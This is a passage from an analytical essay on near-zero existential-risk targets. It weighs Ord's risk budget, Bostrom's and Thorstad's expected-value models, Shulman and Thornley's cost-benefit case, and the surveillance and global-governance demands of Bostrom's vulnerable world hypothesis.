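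The budget is harder to defend when people use it to judge whether a century has kept to its share. In Ord's example, the first century may carry a risk of 1 per cent. Ord thinks the actual risk is about 1 in 6, while Wiblin says that MacAskill had put it below 1 per cent. So two colleagues who had discussed the same arguments disagreed about whether this century's risk was within its share or about seventeen times its share. Ord attributes the difference mainly to their priors, the probabilities each started from before looking at the evidence. He adds that an existential catastrophe is "necessarily unprecedented", so people cannot collect enough examples to settle the matter in the usual scientific way.

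The charge that nothing can reassure people who seek near-zero risk is fair when a government will not stop adding precautions or give up emergency powers without proof that the risk is below some tiny threshold. It mostly fails when people use the target to compare policies or decide what to work on next, though they still need some reason to stop. In the simplest model that Ord discusses, the risk is the same in every century and people can reduce it only in their own. Halving this century's risk then adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 50 per cent or one in a million, so a low risk does not by itself make further precautions pointless. But a second halving would add only a quarter of a century, and removing this century's risk altogether would add one century in total. Because the gains shrink, people can stop when the next precaution's benefits no longer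 outweigh its drawbacks, without proof that they have met the target.

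## Is a near-zero risk worth any price?

People can stop adding precautions when the burden of the next one would outweigh its benefit. But this rule limits nothing in practice if a little more safety justifies almost any sacrifice, as one well-known argument for reducing existential risk seems to imply. A near-zero target could then have absolute priority even though it leaves some risk, and a government that adopted it could ask nearly anything of people alive today.

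### The size of the future

The argument comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper. He conservatively supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them all by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion. So someone who accepted Bostrom's figure, and only wanted to save as many lives as possible, should be willing to pay almost $500 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 100 million. They should also accept a policy that achieved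 the same cut by killing 50 million people. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out, and by the same reasoning a bigger future would justify even greater sacrifices. Greaves and MacAskill have estimated that there could be 10^36 future lives if humanity settled the Milky Way.

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which tells altruists to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, ignores what is sacrificed to do so. In an example from MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth, and governments can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. But that government would make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. Maxipok favours the world government, because a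 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Yet humanity would be giving up 5 per cent of the future's value to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it, which is a bad trade even for someone who cares only about the long-term future.

The rule would be safer to follow if nearly every likely future were either excellent or almost worthless, as Bostrom has suggested. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide this way. A permanent dictator, for example, could build a society of almost any quality.

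A comment on the forum post *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it only has to give good answers more often than the alternatives do. Bostrom does call it a rule of thumb. But rules of thumb have exceptions, and we would expect them where costs are extreme, so on this reading maxipok cannot justify reducing risk at any price.

### What cutting this century's risk is worth

Thorstad thinks Bostrom's tiny cut in risk is actually enormous, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. If the total falls by 1 in 100 million, humanity must then have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long. With a constant risk, the chance of catastrophe must be below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is around 90,000 times higher. People alive today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few later ones, but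 have little influence over the rest.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what it is worth to cut the risk in a single century. He starts with Ord's simple model of a constant risk r, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

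If existential risk is 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks as they were. Their chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. If they survive, they get the value of this century, v, plus the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. So the cut is worth

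fr × v/r = fv

On this model, the value of cutting risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Harris explains why in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper. If the risk is high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is not much to save. If the risk is low, halving it removes only a small amount of risk. Giving up half the century's value to cut the risk by a tenth would therefore be a mistake on this model, whether the risk is high or low.

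If the cut is measured in percentage points, a cut of a given size is worth less to people who think the risk is high. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 0.5v if it is 2 per cent. Bostrom's scenario has a billion lives in each century. By the same formula, at a constant risk of 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would save about 50 lives on average, whereas Bostrom calculated 100 million. By GiveWell's estimate, bed nets could save 50 lives for about $250,000.

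Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century at once, which is closer to what a near-zero target calls for. Its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90 per cent cut is worth 45 centuries. As the cut approaches 100 per cent, its value grows without limit, and removing all risk for ever would have infinite value. So people who insisted on literally zero risk could use this model to justify any sacrifice, and their aim would take absolute priority because it allowed no risk at all. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve zero risk.

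### The time of perils

Most people who think existential risk is high do not expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that some learn to set limits and survive. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now and that, if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level.

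Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by a much lower risk in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

where V is the value of the safe future, which the simple model gives. The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is never more than fv. The rest is the benefit from reaching safety. To get there, humanity has to survive this century, which the cut makes more likely by fr, and then the remaining N − 1 dangerous ones.

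Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving both centuries rises by 1.6 percentage points (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the risk after that is 1 per cent per century, the safe future is worth 99 centuries in expectation, and the cut is worth about 1.6. The table shows how this changes with the later risk and the length of the dangerous period.

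| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but this is a slip, since the formula and his own table both give 16.)

The value of reducing existential risk now depends heavily on how much risk remains later. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through Saturday. If it will last for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

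Very low risk in later centuries is therefore a premise of the argument from the size of the future as well as a goal. Suppose this century's risk is 1 in 6 and humanity then follows Ord's example schedule of falling risks. Humanity would then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting another billion years, which makes the future after this century worth roughly 9 million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 150,000 centuries. Even cutting it by one part in a million would be worth 1.5 centuries, more than the value of the whole present century. But if later generations stay in danger, the same reductions would be worth almost nothing.

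A government that demanded huge sacrifices for the sake of the distant future would need evidence that the danger is great, and also reasons to think that its successors will keep the risk very low for thousands of centuries. Evidence that the danger will persist would weaken its case.

### Can the argument still work?

One reply is that future centuries may be much more valuable than ours, for instance because more people will live in them and live better. Thorstad accepts that this helps, though not much if the risk stays high. If a century's value grows in proportion to how many centuries away it is, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. The cut is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of that number, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube. If the risk is only 0.2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth almost 50,000v when value grows with the square. Growth therefore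 strengthens the case for reducing existential risk far more for optimists about that risk than for pessimists.

Space settlement could make value grow with the cube of time, since settlers spreading in all directions would fill an expanding sphere. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled this with settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending $1 million on humanity's survival does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad objects that settlers would probably take about a thousand years to fill each planet before they needed another, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent. He also points out that many demographers expect the world's population to start falling by 2100, and that one projection leaves only about 30 billion people still to be born.

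A stronger reply is that nobody has to be sure the time of perils will end. If there were just a 1 per cent chance that humanity would follow Ord's schedule after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth about 1,500 centuries. Reducing that value to a single century would require putting the chance at about 1 in 150,000, which seems far too confident. Thorstad replies that even a small probability needs an argument to support it. He adds that the form of the hypothesis matters, because the future would be much less valuable if risk fell but rose again every few centuries. He also expects other doubts, such as whether the future will be good at all, to lower the estimate by further factors of ten.

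His answer weakens the reply but doesn't defeat it. There is still a case for doing a lot about existential risk, because the benefit would matter even if 1,500 centuries were reduced by several factors of ten. Making any sacrifice, however large, is harder to justify because the argument for it depends on multiplying a huge number by a probability that people can only guess, and an honest guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

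Others may object that Thorstad assumes a constant later risk, when the risk might keep falling, as it does on Ord's schedule. The figures above show that a continued fall would make the future far more valuable, but something would have to cause that fall. Thorstad points out that pessimists usually blame the current danger on new technology, and since technology will keep advancing, the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He finds their reasons for expecting a fall unconvincing.

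- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. Uniting them all would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to those who govern them, and the pessimist needs much more than that. He also doubts that voters would accept a government far more patient than they are.
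- Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which richer societies buy more safety, is one of the best arguments in Thorstad's view, but he doubts that it fits risks from new technology.

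Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity that can manage existential risks. Such an entity would keep later risk low by controlling everyone, so anyone who relied on it to justify any sacrifice for near-zero risk would also be accepting much of the control that some readers of Kissinger fear.

### What the present generation would pay for itself

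Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, object on political grounds to the argument from the size of the future. They think it "overshoots" because it supports extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carried even a very small risk. It might also build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents could have no contact with the outside world. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for all this. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not sustain such a policy because it would lose most citizens' support.

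They argue that the cost-benefit analysis American agencies use for road safety justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of one at 17 per cent or more over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

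Shulman and Thornley list measures the United States could take, such as developing vaccines in advance, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, strengthening arms control and funding research on AI safety. They expect ten years of this to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

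These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the ratio is over twenty. The size of the cut is the weakest part of the calculation, since it rests on their judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand worlds like ours. But the measures would still break even if they cut the risk by only about 0.06 points.

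Unlike the argument from the size of the future, this one justifies only limited spending. On the cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though several countries could share the cost. Further spending would also stop being worthwhile long before humanity reached a demanding target. Suppose the risk of a global catastrophe had fallen to 1 in 95 million per century, or about 1 in 950 million per decade. On the same assumptions, removing all the remaining risk for a decade would be worth only about $680,000 to Americans. People who consider only themselves and their contemporaries would not pay for the last reductions in risk, so they would reach the target only if safeguards they had already built got them there at no extra cost.

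Shulman and Thornley think this leaves a fairly small gap between the two policies for now, because the best measures pass both tests and each measure adopted reduces the value of the next. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent risk that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak would lead to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point. But if a monitoring system had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research would remove only a quarter of a point.

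Citizens may also want to pay for the distant future, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should respect this. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists, who are particularly concerned about humanity's long-term future, to persuade others to give more but otherwise to accept the limit of what citizens are willing to pay. This is partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences and partly because people may fear what longtermists would do with power that is not fully accountable. Accepting the limit tells everyone else in advance what they could be made to pay, which is the kind of reassurance that Kissinger's revolutionary power could not offer.

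### What people may do to reach the target

Ord does not think the importance of the future justifies any means of protecting it. In the practical advice near the end of *The Precipice*, he warns against fanaticism, because protecting humanity's future is extremely important but not the only thing that matters. He also warns against giving up integrity when the stakes are high and others are slow to act, and against taking irreversible steps unilaterally.

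There is a good practical reason for the warning against acting alone. If fifty groups could each take some drastic step to protect humanity, and one group badly overestimates the step's benefits, that group is the most likely to act. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this the unilateralist's curse. Asking the people who would live with the results protects against mistakes and also shows them respect.

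Reasons like these may not restrain someone who is sure of being right. Most people think there are firmer limits. A government may not kill one innocent person to save two others, so it certainly may not kill 50 million to make human survival slightly more likely. Bostrom's rule does not override such limits, since he accepts that there are other moral ends. But many people who believe in rights also think they can give way when enough lives are at stake, and 10^16 lives may look like enough. Thorstad lists rights, personal prerogatives, duties to people alive now and aversion to risky gambles among the grounds for resisting the argument. He thinks many of these would be hard-pressed to outweigh the benefits if those really are astronomical, but become stronger once the estimates are lowered.

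Another way to avoid extreme conclusions is to hold that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They find it intuitive that humanity should not give up this future for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If value has an upper limit, some sacrifices are too great to make for a small enough chance of even the best possible future.

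Uncertainty about which moral theory is true can support the target. Bostrom argues that if people are unsure what is valuable, they should preserve humanity's ability to find out, which extinction would destroy. The same uncertainty is a reason to limit what people sacrifice for the target, because a person who gives some credence to rights should not act as if only the number of future lives counted. However, this depends on how people deal with the uncertainty. If they multiply each theory's probability by what it puts at stake, the theory with the largest stakes always prevails. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates with a tenth of the seats could bargain for more spending on safety, but they could not impose a sacrifice that all the others opposed.

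### A target without a price

A near-zero target sets a level of risk but leaves open what humanity should give up to reach it. The target implies an unlimited priority only if we also assume that value has no upper bound, that tiny probabilities count in full, that later generations will keep the risk very low, and that no one's rights limit what may be done. People can reject any of these assumptions and still want existential risk to be close to zero. Ord himself gives strong reasons to protect humanity that do not depend on the number of future lives, such as the interests of people alive today and what we owe to past generations, but these can be weighed against other reasons.

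The target would justify any sacrifice if people treated the number as a limit they may never exceed. Ord calls his risk budget strict. Suppose that one century could keep to a 1 per cent share only by closing every biology laboratory, but could reach 1.1 per cent by closing the few most dangerous ones. Someone who refused to compare these options would be giving the budget absolute priority, whatever their reasons for adopting it. It is more sensible to treat the budget as a family treats its savings. A family that overspends in a medical emergency will have less later, which is a serious cost, but it may still have made the right decision.

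## What control does the vulnerable world hypothesis call for?

The sacrifices for safety discussed so far have mostly been money, slower medical progress or, at the extreme, lives. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis adds the loss of privacy, and perhaps of national independence. It is also the main reason people suspect that very low risk requires almost unlimited control, so the details of what he wrote matter.

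### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, but Bostrom thinks this is because of luck rather than careful technology policy.

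The invention of nuclear weapons shows what Bostrom means by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states now have nuclear weapons. But Szilard could not have known in advance that a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

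Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt and the United States had banned nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the students and professors who had lost their field would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

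In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

The Earth's long history is weak evidence about how easily a person could deliberately cause a nuclear explosion. In Amara's transcript of a 2019 TED conference interview, *How civilization could destroy itself*, Chris Anderson raises the objection that if nuclear explosions were so easy to cause, they would have happened naturally and we would not be here. Bostrom replies that people can easily do things that almost never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks.

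### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is a world order with three features:

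- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
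- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

By this standard even the best-run countries are semi-anarchic, since people still commit murder in all of them.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of the population it is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. World GDP fell by at most 15 per cent in the Great Depression.

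Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that only just reached this bar, so most such disasters would not be existential catastrophes. Bostrom also defines a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but he sets it aside. He wants to know how bad the danger would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government, and he thinks something far short of extinction would be enough. For instance, he expects even people who are very suspicious of surveillance to accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

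Ord's risk budget covers only existential risk, while the vulnerable world hypothesis also counts disasters from which civilization could recover. Someone who adopts the budget could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject Bostrom's remedy, if they were confident that civilization would always recover. Even a world that loses a region every few decades might stay within the budget. A near-zero target requires the remedy only if some future technology threatens permanent disaster and nothing less drastic would be enough.

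### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per attack can endanger civilization even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. But if the same team could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Two terrorist groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, have tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

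In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have retaliated after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because submarines carrying missiles were hard to find. This removed much of the reason to attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each government would then have feared that the other was about to attack, and this fear alone could have started a war that neither wanted.

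In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the combined damage is devastating even without a powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the greenhouse gases people emit raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.

Finally, in a Type-0 vulnerability nobody has bad motives or bad incentives. People adopt a technology after an ordinary amount of checking, and it turns out to have a hidden danger. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment produces the Earth-consuming matter that collider physicists had all but ruled out. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if people would have gone ahead even if they were all cooperating. If the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have tested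 it because they feared Germany would get there first, and that would have been partly a failure of coordination.

### Remedies that fall short

Bostrom rejects the most obvious remedy, a complete halt to invention, because it would require people nearly everywhere to give up inventive work, and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular dangerous lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build. He also thinks people should try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. But developing protection first only helps for a while if destruction remains easier than defence even when both technologies are mature.

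Another approach is to change people's motives, so that fewer of them want to destroy anything. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate follows from not knowing how destructive the technology would be. Suppose that there are 8,200 people in the residual, and that devastating civilization might take any number of them, from one to all 8,200. There are 13 doublings between 1 and 8,200, and suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any of them. Halving the residual protects civilization only if that number falls in the last doubling, between 4,100 and 8,200. The risk therefore falls by one-thirteenth, or about 8 per cent.

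Changing motives could help more when only a few states can do the damage. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help much less in the worse global warming case, where Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of under 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the two figures.

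Secrecy can at best delay the spread of a discovery, since other people can make it too. Trying to keep findings secret can also draw attention to them, as may have happened when scientists debated whether to publish bird flu research. Restricting materials works for uranium, but not for glass and batteries. Punishment deters most people, but some members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. More careful risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on the results.

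Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require two things the world now lacks. States would need to be able to stop any individual or small group, including people no punishment can deter, from doing something highly illegal. The world would also need governance strong enough to make states cooperate where their most vital interests are at stake.

### The High-tech Panopticon

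Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where a hidden guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it and decides what to do.

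The officer might speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation, or send a drone or a police unit. The few people who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with good enough sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

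Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, states could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the technology might reach that price, but he is not estimating what it would cost now. With today's population of 8.2 billion, the bill would be about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts this year's world output at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would take about 0.9 per cent of it. If we adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, output is $222.8 trillion and the share is about 0.5 per cent.

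When Bostrom published the paper in 2019, his claim held only on the adjusted figures. At market exchange rates, the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of world output. Economic growth has since made the claim true on both measures. But the average cost of $140 a head, which is trivial for a rich country, would be 14 per cent of output for a country that produces $1,000 per person. Richer states would probably have to pay for everyone, since the system would be of limited use if it left out whole countries.

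Bostrom adds that at this price the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime. That is plausible, but the savings would come from using the tags against ordinary crime. His argument from black balls gives no reason to do that, since it supports only the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly condemns. The hardware could do little to limit the system to such acts, because a camera that can recognise someone building a bomb can also record everything else they do. Other writers have proposed narrower systems and better safeguards.

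### How reliable would it have to be?

*How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, calls even one person's escape from surveillance "completely unacceptable" if a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use. In his own paper, Bostrom writes of preventing misuse with "virtually perfect reliability".

Suppose a single successful attack would devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would make such an attack and could not be deterred. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so one in a million is 8,200 people. If each of them tries once, and the police stop each attempt with probability p, the chance that they stop all of them is p^8,200. For this to be 90 per cent, p must be 0.9^(1/8,200), or about 99.9987 per cent, which means missing only about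 one attempt in 78,000.

| Attempts the police stop | Average number of successes | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | practically none |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 99.9987% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

A police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of murders would be a miracle by present standards, and here it would almost certainly fail.

The requirement is much weaker if one attack destroys only one city. Suppose it would take 300 ruined cities to devastate civilization. Police who stopped 97 per cent of the attempts would let through about 246, which is horrifying but below the threshold. The case for near-perfect interception therefore rests on technologies that let one person or a small group do global damage, such as an engineered pandemic.

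In other ways the calculation makes the police's task look too easy. It assumes that the attempts are independent, but one plotter who found a way to fool the tags might tell others, and all of them would then have a good chance of succeeding. It also covers only one round of attempts. If the technology remained available and each generation produced another 8,200 attackers, the chance of no success would fall below half after seven generations, even if the police stopped 99.9987 per cent of attempts.

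The number of attackers could change too. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that Bostrom pays little attention to what makes people join it. Ćirković thinks that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize many of its members, and that more surveillance and policing, even if well intentioned, may radicalize others. If the system doubled the number of attackers, it would have to halve its failure rate to keep the risk the same. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but the possibility means we cannot treat the figure of one in a million as a constant.

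Suppose one successful attack with some technology would cause an existential catastrophe, and people make 8,200 attempts per century. The near-zero target of surviving for a billion years requires keeping the risk below 1 in 95 million per century, so the police could miss no more than one attempt in about 780 billion. Nobody could build such a system or check that it worked. Such a world could meet the target only by finding a defence that made the attacks harmless, or by making the technology unavailable. So even the High-tech Panopticon, which is about as much control as anyone has seriously described, would not be enough by itself.

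False alarms are also a problem. If the system wrongly identified one innocent person in 1,000 as a plotter, it would accuse 8.2 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse at most 1 innocent person in 10,000. That would still imprison 820,000 innocent people, roughly the population of San Francisco.

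This total covers the whole time the policy lasts. If the system instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly accusing each person each day, it would wrongly accuse almost 300 million people within a year.

When an alarm goes off in the High-tech Panopticon, an officer first watches the recording and may simply ask for an explanation. Alarms don't usually lead to prison, so mistakes do much less harm. If the software wrongly flagged everyone once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each case, about 380,000 full-time officers could do the work, a small number for the whole world. But if it flagged everyone once a day, the job would take nearly 140 million officers, so the software would still have to be very accurate.

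Watching what people do also gives the police better evidence than guessing who is dangerous, but how much better depends on the technology. Bostrom notes that the police need enough time to step in and must be able to tell preparations for an attack from innocent activities. In the easy nukes scenario, for example, anyone holding a battery and some glass could be an attacker. A system that had to stop 99.9987 per cent of attackers would have to treat much harmless behaviour as suspicious, because every relaxation of the rules would let some plotters through.

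### Enforcement between states

Policing cannot solve every problem, because sometimes states themselves are the danger. In the safe first strike scenario, a government that knew everything its citizens did would still have a reason to attack its rival. Better surveillance might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

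Bostrom thinks effective global governance would make the solution trivial, because a global institution could forbid all states to use the technology destructively. For example, it could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state tried. The hard part is creating the institution. The Cold War superpowers knew they could destroy each other by accident, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of negotiation led to only limited disarmament.

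Some dangers would require both policing and governance. Bostrom imagines a biological technology that would let one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. It would then be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored, unless it could prevent misuse almost perfectly in some other way. A state might refuse to monitor them because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares it, even if it were otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would put the rest of the world in far greater danger.

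This is probably the most troubling step in his argument, because it makes a country's internal policy an international matter. Protecting citizens' privacy threatens nobody today, but in Bostrom's scenario a country that did so would threaten everybody, and he says that other states would certainly have grounds for complaint. He doesn't say what they could do about it, but his description of effective governance fits only an institution that could overrule such a country.

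The controlling power need not be democratic, or even an institution. Bostrom remarks that, for the hypothesis, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. He adds that the capacity he describes need not include the ability to act only by fully legitimate means. Bostrom and van der Merwe also mention a world government and a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no position on which would be best. The remark about a superpower concerns what would be enough to prevent devastation, not what would be fair or desirable. Whether such a power would leave everyone else insecure, as Kissinger argued of a state that seeks absolute security, is a separate question.

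The vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to build institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies. That reason does not extend to making states cooperate on trade, taxes or anything else that could not devastate civilization.

### Building it in advance

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up the surveillance after a black ball appears. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. The warning might be as short as a few hours, whereas a system like the High-tech Panopticon would take years to build and international agreements can take decades.

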